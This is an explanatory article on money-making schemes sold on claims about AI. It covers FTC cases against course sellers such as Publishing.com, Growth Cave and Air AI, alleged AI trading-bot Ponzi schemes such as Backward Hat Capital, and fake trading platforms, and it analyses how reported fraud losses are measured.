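Publishing.com's software may well have worked as advertised. Christian and Rasmus Mikkelsen launched their course on publishing audiobooks and e-books in September 2019 as Audio Income Academy. They renamed it AI Publishing Academy in April 2023, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Publishing.com, LLC*, a complaint announced in April 2026 and formally issued that July. The course cost $1,995. An add-on, generally priced at $9,800, included more coaching and a program called Publishing.ai, which the company said would generate outlines, manuscripts and drafts. Language models can do this, and the FTC did not allege that the program failed to.

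The company told buyers in 2024 that they could make $1,000 to $3,000 a month working one hour a day. Buyers complained about the costs that came after the writing, especially advertising. One reported spending more than $49,000 on it without building a profitable business. Software that drafts books quickly probably makes this problem worse, because every buyer can use it and all of them need readers.

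The course also sold well before it had AI in its name. Entrepreneur's *A Company That Made $50M Selling Side Hustle Courses* reports that Publishing.com took in nearly $50 million in 2022, the year before the name change.

The FTC's three charges concerned earnings, refunds and testimonials, with no separate charge about AI. The company and the Mikkelsens agreed to pay $1.5 million and to make earnings claims only with a reasonable basis. Unlike the owners of Air AI and Growth Cave, they may keep selling business programs. The FTC said in its announcement that most buyers never made the promised income. In its complaint, it said only that many had made no profit, and it gave no percentage.

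### Upgrades and loans

The add-on at Publishing.com cost almost five times as much as the course, and the company's coaches encouraged people already enrolled to buy it. In December 2022, Growth Cave began offering course buyers a far more expensive upgrade, Digital Freedom Mastermind, for another $30,000 to $50,000. The company promised to write, film and test the advertisements, launch the course and keep improving the results. According to the FTC, hundreds of people paid but still had to film and run their own advertisements.

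Growth Cave had said only 25 places were available. About 100 buyers came to an event in Austin in April 2023, where many told the company's leaders that they were getting no useful support or making no sales.

The failure of Growth Cave's course helped the company sell its upgrade. Customers stuck halfway through the course had already spent thousands of dollars, and the upgrade offered the help they had lacked. Concluding that Growth Cave was bad at helping people would have meant accepting that their first payment was lost. The first sale also gave the company a list of people who trusted it and could find the money.

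In November 2023, Growth Cave began offering its customers a program called Buffalo Bridge, promising to repair their credit and help them get up to $50,000 in "institutional funding" at 0% interest. The company described Buffalo Bridge as a partner, although it was Growth Cave under another name. Customers paid $6,800 in advance and then learned that getting the funding meant applying for several business credit cards with introductory 0% rates. They also had to pay monthly fees for credit monitoring from OrcaBoost, another company that Lee-Tyson and his co-chief executive, Osmany Batte, had set up. A customer who bought the course program, the upgrade and Buffalo Bridge at the highest prices would have paid $66,600, before any advertising costs.

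The FTC alleged that Air AI set its price according to what each buyer could pay. When one man could not afford $30,000 for the Access Card, the company offered to help him borrow $15,000 and take the rest from his future sales, but he never made any sales. Another man paid a $2,500 deposit and borrowed $17,000. Air AI arranged loans through its own financing platform at rates of up to 24.99%. At the highest rate, interest on $17,000 starts at about $354 a month, which the borrower owes even if the business earns nothing.

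### Refund guarantees

These loans seemed less risky because the sellers guaranteed results or refunds. The table compares the guarantees with what the FTC alleged buyers encountered.

| Offer | Guarantee | What buyers encountered |
|---|---|---|
| Air AI Access Card | In one contract, a full refund if revenue from using Air AI did not reach twice the price within six months | Months of delay, and rarely any payment |
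| Air AI license | In some contracts, a full buyback for any reason, but no sooner than 120 days after signing | Conditions such as a minimum number of AI calls, and rarely any payment even to those who qualified |
| Growth Cave course program | At least $10,000 in profit | A contract, usually sent after payment, that only promised to keep working with the buyer until the profit arrived |
| Publishing.com course | A full refund for 12 months, "no questions asked" | After three days, buyers had to publish a book of 25,000 words or a two-hour audiobook to be considered (October 2024 to March 2025) |
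| Publishing.com add-on | A 12-month money-back guarantee | Six months of membership, six coaching calls, ten workshops and a book outline made with the AI software |

A course seller can reasonably require some evidence that a customer tried the program before giving a refund, because the customer could otherwise take all the lessons and then ask for the money back. Publishing.com, however, advertised a refund with no questions asked and put its conditions in a long terms page that buyers had little reason to open. According to the FTC, one man who asked for a refund the week he bought the program was told he first had to write several books and keep them on sale for a year. The company also wanted 5% of the revenue from those books, which even its terms did not mention.

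Growth Cave had a money-back guarantee, but its contract let it refuse to return any money as long as it offered to keep helping the customer. In one recorded call, a salesperson mentioned the guarantee more than 30 times and called it a "safety net." He said the prospect would get back the $9,800 price and make $10,000 on top.

Air AI's refund terms were more generous, but the company did not have the money to honor them. In August 2024 co-owner Ryan O'Donnell told several buyers by email that the company was "completely out of cash" and that the owners had spent every dollar they had. Air AI kept selling licenses afterward. One man waiting for his refund worried that it would have to come from "other people like me." A guarantee is worth very little if the company cannot pay, however fair the terms, and buyers usually cannot see the company's accounts.

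### Testimonials and selective offers

The four people whose success stories Growth Cave used to advertise its phone-sales program were its own employees, and they seem to have been the only graduates it ever hired. Another success story came from Andrew Imbesi, who had supposedly made $56,000 in a month. When a prospective buyer of the expensive upgrade asked to speak to a past customer, Growth Cave referred him to Imbesi. According to the FTC, neither Growth Cave nor Imbesi mentioned that Imbesi had a business arrangement to offer financing to the company's new customers. Lee-Tyson later used Imbesi's video to advertise PassiveApps, saying that the people in the testimonials had enrolled in that program.

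Publishing.com displayed more than 200 video testimonials. The FTC alleged that some came from employees or people connected to them, and that the company did not disclose this until at least December 2024. The company ran a testimonial contest with a $10,000 grand prize and offered free coaching in exchange for five-star reviews. At times it gave refunds only to customers who provided a positive testimonial, so some testimonials may have come from customers seeking refunds.

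Sellers also presented themselves as selective. Growth Cave described its sales call as "vetting," and Air AI's salespeople told prospects they were "perfect" candidates for a limited number of licenses. In 2021 the FTC had sent business-coaching companies its Notice of Penalty Offenses on money-making opportunities. Mondaq's *FTC Issues Third Round of Notices of Penalty Offenses* lists false scarcity, false screening and unrepresentative testimonials among the practices in the notice. It also questions whether courts would accept a mass mailing based on decades-old rulings as adequate warning.

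### When results really do depend on the buyer

The sellers' best defense is that they provided tools and lessons, that results depend on how buyers use them, and that some buyers succeeded. This is often true of honest business training. If a seller describes the work and costs accurately and promises no particular income, a buyer who never finishes a book has no good reason to call the course a fraud.

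The FTC's evidence also does not rule out the defense that buyers who earned nothing had not done the work. The agency published no overall sales or earnings figures for buyers of Air AI, Growth Cave or Publishing.com, and it did not say how many of them had quit early and how many had followed the instructions.

The defense that buyers did too little fails when the seller promised that little effort was needed. Growth Cave's Lee-Tyson offered people passive income without doing any work. The defense also fails when the seller holds buyers up. Some Air AI buyers could not open a lesson until they had finished the previous one, which made it very hard to earn anything within the guarantee period. Growth Cave's buyers had to wait for the company's approval before they could launch.

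Some buyers failed despite doing the work. The Air AI license holder worked for months on his test agent, several Growth Cave customers ran their courses for 30 days or more without a profit, and a Publishing.com customer spent $49,000 on advertising. These are individual accounts that the FTC selected.

The claim that some buyers succeed means little without the total number of buyers. In June 2024 Publishing.com said that more than 200 students had used its system to quit their jobs. The company's revenue in 2022 was nearly $50 million. If every customer that year had bought both the course and the add-on, for $11,795, there would have been about 4,200 customers, and 200 would be about 5% of them. If each had spent about $2,000, as was typical of the people whose complaints Entrepreneur describes, there would have been about 25,000 customers, and 200 would be less than 1%. The share who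 quit their jobs was probably lower still, because the 200 came from several years of sales, though other students may have earned smaller amounts.

Growth Cave did not track what its buyers earned, so it could not have made even this rough estimate from its own records. It sometimes blamed customers who complained, and Batte promoted his ability to fix negative "mindsets." Without earnings data, the company could not tell whether the mindset or the program was at fault.

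## How AI trading bots are used to raise money

People who put money into a trading bot often receive only an account balance on a screen, rather than something they can inspect and test, such as a store or a software license. The operator controls the balance shown and usually holds the money as well.

Operators of AI trading bot schemes have taken money in two main ways. Some run a Ponzi scheme, in which a fund credits investors with steady returns and pays withdrawals out of new deposits. Others build a fake trading platform that displays invented gains, then block withdrawals once the customer has deposited enough.

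### Backward Hat Capital and the 6% month

Phillip Williams, 51, and Devin Johnson, 29, founded Backward Hat Capital, a group of investment funds in Indiana, around 2022. Federal agents arrested both men on November 18, 2026. Prosecutors in New York charged them with securities fraud and two counts of conspiracy, and the SEC and the CFTC filed civil suits. None of these cases has gone to trial, so the account below consists of allegations.

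Backward Hat told investors that it would convert their money into cryptocurrency and use it for high-frequency currency trading. *Backward Hat Capital* (Stone, 2026), a summary of the SEC's announcement, reports that the firm described the strategy as AI-driven and claimed that it "always" returned at least 6% a month. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Two Individuals Charged In $600 Million Ponzi Scheme* (2026), refers to a "proprietary trading algorithm" but does not mention AI, so a list of AI frauds compiled from it would omit this case.

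Investors followed their supposed gains on an online dashboard. It showed monthly returns of 6.01% to 7.21%, according to *백워드 햇, 10월 이후 약 3억 5,000만 달러는 코인 전환 없이 모였다* (채, 2026), a Korean news report on the complaints. At least one fund, which the firm called "aggressive," posted higher returns.

Prosecutors allege that Williams simply chose these numbers. *'Let's do 9.91'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes text messages from the criminal complaint in which an employee asked Williams each month what return to post. In May the employee suggested 10.01% for the aggressive fund. Williams asked for the previous month's figure and, when told it was 9.51%, replied, "Let's do 9.91 bumped it up a bit."

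A fund that trades can calculate its return from its account records, so its chief executive doesn't need to choose the number. Williams justified his number by comparing it with the previous month's return and mentioned no trading result. He could perhaps argue that he was approving an estimate until the final figures arrived, but that is hard to reconcile with the reason he gave.

Backward Hat also gave investors an "Independent Financial Audit" that praised its "strong financial integrity." The SEC says Joseph Anderson, who ran a training and consulting firm in Denver, prepared the audit reports. Anderson is not an accountant, and his firm does not perform financial audits. According to the SEC, he and Williams had also co-founded another company, Droplight, and Anderson personally received about $2.5 million of investors' money.

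According to the audit reports, one of the funds held $246 million on July 31, 2025, a balance the reports said was confirmed by bank statements. The SEC says the fund's bank account held $1.00 that day. Trading funds can legitimately keep nearly all their money with a broker, but that would not explain why the audit cited bank statements as proof of $246 million. The balance also exceeded the roughly $210 million that, by the SEC's count, all of Backward Hat's funds together had raised by the end of September 2025. A balance that large would have required trading gains, and the SEC says there was little or no currency trading.

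Johnson's previous experience, according to the SEC, was in selling used sneakers, but Williams had real credentials for much of this time. *Veteran Indiana financial advisor at center of alleged $600 million Ponzi* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he was a registered investment adviser with Kingsview Wealth Management from April 2020 to January 2025 and had earlier worked at Merrill Lynch. Anyone who looked him up during the first two and a half years of the alleged fraud would have found that he was registered. At least five of his advisory clients invested. Backward Hat's marketing also mentioned his Series 7 license, which allows a person to sell most kinds of securities, although the SEC says he had not held it since 2020.

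### Where Backward Hat's money went

The SEC says Backward Hat paid more than $250 million to earlier investors and more than $220 million to the founders and their companies. Sales agents who recruited investors received over $50 million. If these payments do not overlap, they total at least $520 million of the roughly $560 million the SEC says the funds raised.

The SEC estimates that Williams took more than $147 million and Johnson more than $45 million. The money allegedly paid for exotic cars, expensive homes, private flights and some of Johnson's gambling. Droplight, which sponsored racing teams in IndyCar and NASCAR, received $31 million through a company Williams owned.

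Some of the money followed the first part of the route investors had heard about. Of the $210 million raised up to September 2025, about $109 million went to the funds' account at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which converted it. The founders and one other recipient then reportedly moved more than $56 million of this into personal crypto accounts. About $40 million reached three trading platforms, where some of it went into other crypto trades but little or none into currency trading.

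Backward Hat raised about $350 million more between October 2025 and October 2026, and sent none of it to Coinbase. An investor who asked early on for proof that the money was being converted could have seen real transfers, but these would not have shown that a trading algorithm existed or that anyone was trading currencies with the money.

The authorities give different totals for the money raised. The SEC's figure is about $560 million, the CFTC's is more than $550 million from at least 2,100 people, and prosecutors say more than $600 million from over 2,000. The Department of Justice does not explain the difference in its announcement, but different cutoff dates may account for some of it. Backward Hat took in around $27 million a month in its last year, so counting another six weeks would add about $40 million. Prosecutors may also have included accounts that the SEC left out, such as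 those of AI Capital and Traders Point Capital, two fund series through which Johnson raised money with a similar pitch.

Prosecutors give lower figures than the SEC for two of the amounts. They say Williams received more than $130 million and earlier investors received more than $200 million. All of these figures are minimums, so they do not contradict one another, and the agencies probably counted different accounts or stopped at different dates. None of the totals measures what investors lost, because much of the money went back to some of them.

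By the summer of 2026, investors were waiting for withdrawals. Williams blamed changes in "international requirements," then new arrangements with brokers, and, on November 13, a company that supposedly verified identities. On October 9, Backward Hat and related bank accounts held about $500,000. Judging by the SEC's figures, investors had put in at least $300 million more than they had received back. The promised return of 6% a month on $300 million is $18 million, so the cash would have covered less than one day of it.

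Backward Hat was still looking for customers that month. When an undercover agent from the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, wrote to the firm posing as an investor, it replied that it was "accepting new investors at the moment."

After the CFTC sued, the federal court in southern Indiana issued a temporary restraining order, froze the defendants' assets and ordered a temporary receiver, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Charges 11 Companies and Two Indiana Executives in $550 Million Fraud* (2026).

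### How long a fund can pay 6% a month without earning anything

A return of 6% a month sounds modest beside some crypto advertisements, but it compounds quickly. If an investor leaves the gains in the account, the balance after *n* months is:

balance = deposit × 1.06ⁿ

The promised balance slightly more than doubles each year, growing by about 101%. An investor who put in $10,000 would expect almost $330,000 after five years.

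A fund that earns nothing still owes these balances and can pay them only from deposits. Suppose it takes in $1 million of new money every month and its operators steal none of it. The table shows two ways investors might behave. They could treat the investment as passive income, withdrawing their 6% every month and leaving the original deposit in place, or they could leave everything in the fund for a year and then withdraw the doubled balance.

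| Month | Monthly income due | Cash left | Due to investors leaving after a year | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1.00 million | $0 | $1.00 million |
| 6 | $0.30 million | $5.10 million | $0 | $6.00 million |
| 12 | $0.66 million | $8.04 million | $0 | $12.00 million |
| 13 | $0.72 million | $8.32 million | $2.01 million | $10.99 million |
| 17 | $0.96 million | $8.84 million | $2.01 million | $6.94 million |
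| 18 | $1.02 million | $8.82 million | $2.01 million | $5.93 million |
| 23 | $1.32 million | $7.82 million | $2.01 million | $0.87 million |
| 24 | $1.38 million | $7.44 million | $2.01 million | $0.15 million short |
| 30 | $1.74 million | $3.90 million | | |
| 34 | $1.98 million | $0.34 million | | |
| 35 | $2.04 million | $0.70 million short | | |

If investors take a monthly income, withdrawals exceed new deposits from month 18, and the fund runs out of money in month 35. If they leave after a year, withdrawals exceed deposits in month 13, and the money runs out in month 24. In both cases the fund still has millions in cash when withdrawals first exceed deposits, so it keeps paying every investor on time until the money runs out. Investors therefore cannot tell from a perfect payment record during that period whether the fund is trading.

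The fund fails much sooner if its operators take money out. By the SEC's figures, Backward Hat's founders and sales agents received about 48% of what the funds raised. If the imaginary fund loses that share of each deposit and pays a monthly income, withdrawals exceed what is left of new deposits in month 10, and it cannot pay investors in full in month 19.

Unwithdrawn gains and faster recruitment help explain how Backward Hat lasted for more than four years. Investors who leave their gains in the account cost the fund nothing, and a return that doubles their money every year gives them a strong reason to leave it there. Faster recruitment also postpones the collapse. Backward Hat raised on average about $5.4 million a month up to September 2025 and about five times as much afterward. That growth would have paid for many withdrawals, but it also added hundreds of millions of dollars to what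 the fund owed.

### A bot that promised 2.2% a day

In April 2023, state securities regulators, including Texas's, acted against YieldTrust.ai, which advertised a crypto trading bot with returns of up to 2.2% a day. Compounded daily at that rate, $1,000 would double in 32 days and grow to about $2.8 million in a year.

The seller can use the words "up to" to excuse lower returns, but they do little to make the offer plausible. A bot that earned 1.1% a day, half the advertised maximum, would still turn $1,000 into about $54,000 in a year with daily compounding.

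If a fund earned nothing, received the same amount in new deposits every day and paid investors 2.2% of their original deposits daily, its daily payouts would exceed new deposits from day 47, and it would run out of money on day 92. An operator who makes this promise has to recruit very quickly, persuade people not to withdraw, or plan to disappear within a few months.

### Mirror Trading International and Cash FX

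Mirror Trading International, a South African company, had used a supposed trading bot to raise far more money than Backward Hat. The CFTC sued it and its chief executive, Cornelius Johannes Steynberg, in June 2022. According to the agency, the company accepted at least 29,421 bitcoin, worth more than $1.7 billion in March 2021, from people who believed its software would trade currencies for them, including at least 23,000 people in the United States.

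Steynberg did not answer the suit. In April 2023 a federal court in Texas entered a default judgment ordering him to pay more than $1.7 billion in restitution and a civil penalty of the same size. That September it ordered the company to pay $1.7 billion in restitution. In South Africa, where the company was already in liquidation, the High Court in the Western Cape declared its business an unlawful Ponzi scheme in April 2023. Police in Brazil arrested Steynberg, by then a fugitive, in 2021, and he reportedly died there in 2024.

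These rulings, especially the South African one, make Mirror Trading International a better-supported example of a bot-based Ponzi scheme than Backward Hat.

The method does not depend on AI. In September 2026 the CFTC sued Cash FX Group, a currency-trading pool based in Panama, over an alleged Ponzi scheme that used multilevel marketing. *Never a losing day* (Romero, 2026) reports that the pool collected over $950 million through 400,000 accounts and promised up to 15% a week, but put less than 1% of the money into trading. Earning 15% every week for a year would multiply a deposit by more than 1,400.

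### Fake platforms and blocked withdrawals

Customers of a fake trading platform deposit money through what looks like a brokerage or crypto exchange, but the deposits go to accounts the operator controls. The website can copy real market prices and display trades that nobody made. The balance is only a number on a web page, so the operator can show a profit at no cost and does not need to keep paying earlier investors.

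In December 2025 the SEC sued three purported crypto platforms, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor, and four "investment clubs," including one called AI Wealth. The defendants allegedly took at least $14 million from US retail investors.

1. The clubs advertised on social media and invited people who responded to join WhatsApp groups.
2. In the groups, people posing as financial professionals shared investment tips that AI had supposedly generated.
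3. Once members trusted the tips, the clubs directed them to open and fund accounts on the platforms, which claimed to have government licenses.
4. The clubs and platforms then offered members tokens that real businesses were supposedly issuing. According to the SEC, neither the tokens nor the companies behind them existed, and no trading took place.
5. Members who tried to withdraw their money heard that they had to pay fees first.

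This scheme used AI to help sell its advice, and members did not have to believe that a bot was trading for them. Much of the persuasion probably came from the group chat. A person who sees a suspicious advertisement alone may ignore it. In a group, members cannot tell how many of the others are real, and when those others seem to be following the same tips and making money, doubting them can feel like missing out.

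Customers pay the final fee because they believe the imaginary profit is real. Suppose a customer has deposited $20,000 and the screen shows a balance of $100,000. Another $10,000 in "tax" seems a small amount to pay to release that balance, but it would add to the $20,000 the customer has already lost. A genuine broker could normally deduct its own charges from the balance, but the scheme's operator has to ask for new money because the balance doesn't exist.

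In September 2026, the SEC brought further cases over platform schemes, involving Cryptoaiml and TSAI Capital. The alleged methods in this group of cases include impersonating financial advisers and making false regulatory filings, as well as the advertisements and WhatsApp groups. Impersonation and false filings can mislead someone who makes only a quick check, because a search for the adviser finds a real person with a real record, and a search for the company may find its name on a government website.

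*Crypto scammers used SEC's website to lure investors* (Adejumo, 2026) reports that the SEC removed filings from its website that BG Wealth and DSJ Exchange had allegedly used to make a $130 million crypto fraud look legitimate. Companies can submit many kinds of documents to the SEC's public database without the agency first checking that the contents are true, so a filing there does not show that the SEC approved the business.

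Authorities outside the United States have described similar platforms. In March 2024 Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre reported the case of a man who saw a deepfake interview with Elon Musk on social media, followed the link and registered. He received an account manager and a dashboard that showed his investment making a profit. When he tried to withdraw his money, he was locked out of the account, and he lost A$80,000 in cryptocurrency. Australians reported losing more than A$8 million to online trading platform scams in 2023.

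In May 2024, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission warned about "Quantum AI," which claimed to trade cryptocurrency with AI. The regulator suspected that the operators were using deepfakes of Elon Musk to present him as the technology's developer. Hong Kong police acted to block the related websites and social media pages.

A fake platform can let customers make a small withdrawal early on to encourage larger deposits. If someone deposits $500, withdraws $100 and then deposits $20,000, the operator has paid out $100 to obtain $20,000. A successful withdrawal doesn't prove that a platform is real, though customers often regard it as a careful test. Ponzi schemes also pay withdrawals to attract more money. Backward Hat paid earlier investors around 45% of what it raised, and many of them presumably told friends that they had been paid.

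### Nathan Fuller's arbitrage bots

Nathan Fuller of Cypress, Texas, allegedly used both Ponzi payments and fake account statements. On May 28, 2026, the SEC (2026) charged him with raising about $12.3 million from roughly 150 investors between October 2022 and mid-2024. Fuller said his proprietary AI bots would do high-frequency crypto arbitrage, buying an asset on one exchange and quickly selling it for slightly more on another.

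Arbitrage makes a convincing story because it is a real strategy and sounds almost free of risk. Professional traders profit from price gaps between exchanges, but their trades close the gaps, so the gaps tend to be small and short-lived. A trader also has to pay the exchanges' fees, and the price may move before the second half of the trade goes through.

Fuller also allegedly told investors that a surety bond secured their money and that the FDIC insured it, according to Securities Docket's *SEC Alleges Crypto Asset Fraud Scheme Involving "Proprietary AI-Based Trading Bots"*. The FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, does not cover losses on crypto trading.

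The SEC says the bots did not work as Fuller described, which leaves open whether he had some kind of program. It alleges that he spent at least $6.2 million on personal expenses and used about $5.5 million for Ponzi-like payments. That is about $11.7 million, or 95% of what he raised, and even excellent software could not have earned the promised returns with the remaining $600,000. Prosecutors have won a criminal conviction in the case of the crypto fund Block Bits, which also involved a supposed trading program.

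### What trading software can and cannot do

The CFTC warned the public about these offers in January 2024, in a customer advisory titled *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*. The agency said AI cannot predict the future or sudden market changes, and cited Mirror Trading International's losses as an example of what can happen to people who believe it can.

The statement about prediction is too strong if taken literally. Professional firms have used software for decades to make forecasts that are slightly better than chance, and some have become very rich. Virtu Financial, an American trading firm, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. A record with almost no losing days can therefore be real, which weakens the common advice that any such record must be fake.

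Virtu earned its money mainly as a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell and keeps the small difference between the two prices. Its results were steady largely because it made an enormous number of trades. A program that wins $1 on 51% of its trades and loses $1 on the rest will lose money on about 38% of days if it makes 100 independent trades a day. If it makes 10,000, it will lose money on only about 2% of days.

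Backward Hat's claim was much more ambitious because it combined this steadiness with a very high return on hundreds of millions of dollars. Market makers cannot earn the same rate on any amount of money, because they earn the small difference between buying and selling prices only when other people want to trade.

The Medallion fund, which the American firm Renaissance Technologies runs with automated strategies, has perhaps the best long-term record of any trading fund. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts its average annual return from 1988 to 2018 at about 66% before fees and 39% after. The return before fees is equivalent to about 4.3% a month, which is less than Backward Hat's supposed minimum of 6%.

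Trading strategies tend to earn less as more money goes into them, because large orders move prices against the trader. A firm with an excellent strategy therefore has a reason to keep other people's money out of it. Renaissance Technologies, for example, closed its Medallion fund to new outside investors in the 1990s and later returned the outside money it still held. It has kept the fund from growing too large by paying out profits.

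Many honest funds started by seeking investors because their founders had a new strategy but little capital. Software that really doubled money every year would soon remove that need. A trader who started with $1 million and earned 6% a month would have more than $1 billion after ten years, if the strategy could absorb that much. Backward Hat's founders instead spent over $50 million on sales agents to bring in other people's savings.

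AI models have become far more capable since the CFTC wrote its advisory, but professional traders can use them too. When a firm uses a model to find a pattern that predicts prices, other firms with similar models are likely to find it too, and their trading reduces the profit. Better AI may help a firm stay ahead of its competitors for a time, but it cannot give every buyer of the same bot an advantage over everyone else in the market.

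Real trading software can also lose money quickly. In August 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, a large American market maker, sent out many unintended orders and cost the firm about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. A seller with a working bot could therefore describe its past results and risks, but could not honestly promise a profit every month.

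## Who buys these offers and what they lose

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, including more than $7.9 billion to investment scams, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's March testimony to Congress. Both figures include money lost to supposed AI trading bots, but nobody knows how much.

### What the loss figures include

The FTC keeps consumers' fraud reports in a database called Consumer Sentinel, which also takes in complaints from other agencies and from companies. In its December report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) explained that its "investment scams" category combines complaints about miscellaneous investments and investment advice with complaints about trading in stocks and commodity futures. A fake trading platform fits in that category, but an automated store or a license to resell software fits better under "business and job opportunities",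 which also includes fake job offers. According to the FTC, reported losses to job and employment agency scams alone rose from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024, so growth in the wider category may not come from stores or courses at all.

No official US data series separately tracks schemes marketed as using AI. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, notes that the FTC's October 2026 report on older adults has no data on scams using AI. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) builds on FBI data to give a figure of $6.3 billion for "AI-enabled fraud" in 2025. But according to Techlicious, the FBI's annual report treats AI as a tool criminals use to fake celebrity endorsements and impersonate executives. Such a count could include an ordinary crypto fraud advertised with a deepfake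 but miss a store seller who falsely claimed that AI chose the products.

AARP, an organization for older Americans, notes that the FBI's and FTC's figures also overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, has asked the agencies to agree on a definition of a scam and produce a single estimate of how many people are affected, but they have done neither.

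Enforcement cases give a rough minimum for losses. The totals for six sellers that advertised AI (Automators, Ascend, FBA Machine, Click Profit, Air AI and Growth Cave) add up to about $146 million over several years, including some sales from before they mentioned AI. Backward Hat Capital allegedly raised almost four times as much, though it repaid a large part of that to investors. Most of the money in known cases therefore went into trading schemes, even though the FTC has sued more sellers of stores and courses.

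### How much a typical victim loses

The FTC testified that the "average" loss to investment scams in 2025 was over $10,000. This is probably the median, meaning that half of the victims lost more. If the mean had been only slightly above $10,000, nearly 790,000 people would have had to report losing money to investment scams to reach the $7.9 billion total. That would be more than a quarter of all fraud reports that year. The FTC's median for 2024 was similar, at a little over $9,000.

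Other organizations report very different medians. *Top Ten Scams of 2025*, from the complaint site Fraud.org, uses a small set of complaints, while the Better Business Bureau (BBB) collects far more through its Scam Tracker. The BBB figures below come from the Greenwich Free Press article *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends*.

| Source | Reports received in 2025, all types | Median loss to investment scams |
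|---|---|---|
| FTC | 3 million | Over $10,000, if "average" means median |
| *Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026) | 1,376 | $30,000 |
| BBB Scam Tracker | 146,000 | $5,000 |

The sixfold difference probably reflects who complains to each organization, and perhaps how each one sorts complaints. Even the highest median is well below the $45,000 that Click Profit charged for its cheapest listed package, not including inventory.

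Scammers most often made contact by text message in 2025, but scams that began on social media led to the largest losses. People aged 60 and over reported losing $750 million to scams that began there, and investment scams accounted for 56% of that (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*). That is about $420 million, or 40% of everything older adults reported losing to investment scams. The true share may be higher because some people do not say how the scammer reached them.

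The median loss for older adults was much lower on social media ($599) than by phone ($3,000). In 2024, their most common losses on social media were to shopping scams, which usually involve small sums and pull the median down. The lower median therefore does not mean that an investment advertisement on social media is less dangerous than a phone call. The FTC warns that platforms do not always vet advertisers thoroughly.

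### Are the buyers mostly old?

Adjusted for population, Americans aged 60 and over were 14% less likely than those aged 18 to 59 to report a fraud loss in 2025, though older people lose more money per victim. The FTC found that in 2024 older adults were also much less likely to report losing money to investment and job scams.

Almazora reports that older adults were more than twice as likely as younger adults to report losing over $100,000. Such losses made up 6% of older adults' loss reports in 2025 and 70% of the money they reported losing. One reason is that older adults tend to have more savings to lose. Novak notes that baby boomers hold about half of US wealth.

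A survey of 1,696 adults by AARP (2026) seems to show the opposite, since 41% of people over 50 said they had been fraud victims, compared with 35% of younger adults. However, the survey also counted stolen personal information, and older people have had more years to be defrauded.

### Why estimates of unreported losses differ so much

People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025. In its October 2026 report, the FTC estimated that their actual losses were between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). Novak gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion, but *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026) also gives $13.3 billion.

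The FTC explained its method in the previous year's report, which put losses in 2024 at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. The 2025 estimates presumably follow the same method. The agency divides reported losses by the share of losses it thinks people report:

estimated losses = reported losses ÷ share reported

That share comes from a study by Devesh Raval, an FTC economist, who checked whether victims named in the records of nine FTC cases had complained. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was larger. The high estimate applies the 6.7% rate to every loss of $1,000 or more. The low estimate assumes instead that everyone who lost at least $10,000 reported it.

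The next table shows both estimates for 2024, recalculated from the FTC's rounded figures. Because of the rounding, the high total is slightly less than $81.5 billion.

| Size of loss | Reported losses attributed to older adults | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.03 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.22 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
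| $10,000 or more | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion | $75.7 billion |
| Total | $5.3 billion | $10.1 billion | $80.7 billion |

The reported total here is $5.3 billion, higher than the $2.4 billion the FTC published for 2024, because the agency attributed a share of the reports that gave no age to older adults and included some FBI data.

The estimates differ only in how they treat losses of $10,000 or more. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that large, so applying the 6.7% rate to these victims is a guess. The assumption that all of them complain is almost certainly wrong. If half had reported their losses, the total would be about $15 billion, and if a quarter had, about $25 billion.

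Most buyers of automated stores lost amounts in this uncertain range. They had more reason to complain than someone who lost $100 to a fake shop, but some had signed contracts that forbade criticism or still hoped for a refund. Investors in a Ponzi scheme may not complain while their account balance keeps rising. The reported losses from AI income schemes can't be reliably converted into a true total.

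### Buyers in the complaints and court cases

No one has surveyed a representative sample of these buyers. Most information about them comes from complaints, court declarations and interviews, and regulators and journalists tend to select the people with the clearest stories and largest losses.

Many of the buyers in these accounts were trying to make their savings last. A customer of Click Profit had put in his life savings. The multilevel marketing scheme 8 Figure Dream Lifestyle, which had no AI product, aimed some of its advertising at older people who needed money for living expenses or retirement. The FTC quotes its promise to "[m]ake sure those golden years are actually 'Golden'!" Three of its leaders later received prison sentences for conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

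The same FTC report describes a business-coaching scheme run by Stuart Smith and the reality television star Jennifer Shah. The scheme sold services such as website design, often to older adults who did not own a computer. These customers could hardly have run an online business, so they depended entirely on the seller's promise to do the work. Sellers of automated businesses make the same promise to people who own a computer but have no time or experience.

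Other buyers had little money and borrowed to pay. The FTC said in 2024, when it announced its case against Ascend, that customers were left with "depleted bank accounts and hefty credit card bills." A seller that arranges credit can reach people who don't have $30,000 in savings, and these buyers may see the promised monthly income as their only way to repay the loan.

Some schemes recruited within a community. Ganadores ("winners"), the subject of an FTC case, was sold to Spanish speakers. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC alleged that the sellers made false claims about an "infallible" system that combined e-commerce with real-estate investing. Selling in Spanish can reassure customers who find English contracts and financial terms hard to follow. It may also keep them away from English-language reviews and warnings. The Business Opportunity Rule addresses part of this problem by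 requiring sellers who make their offer in Spanish to give the written disclosures in Spanish too.

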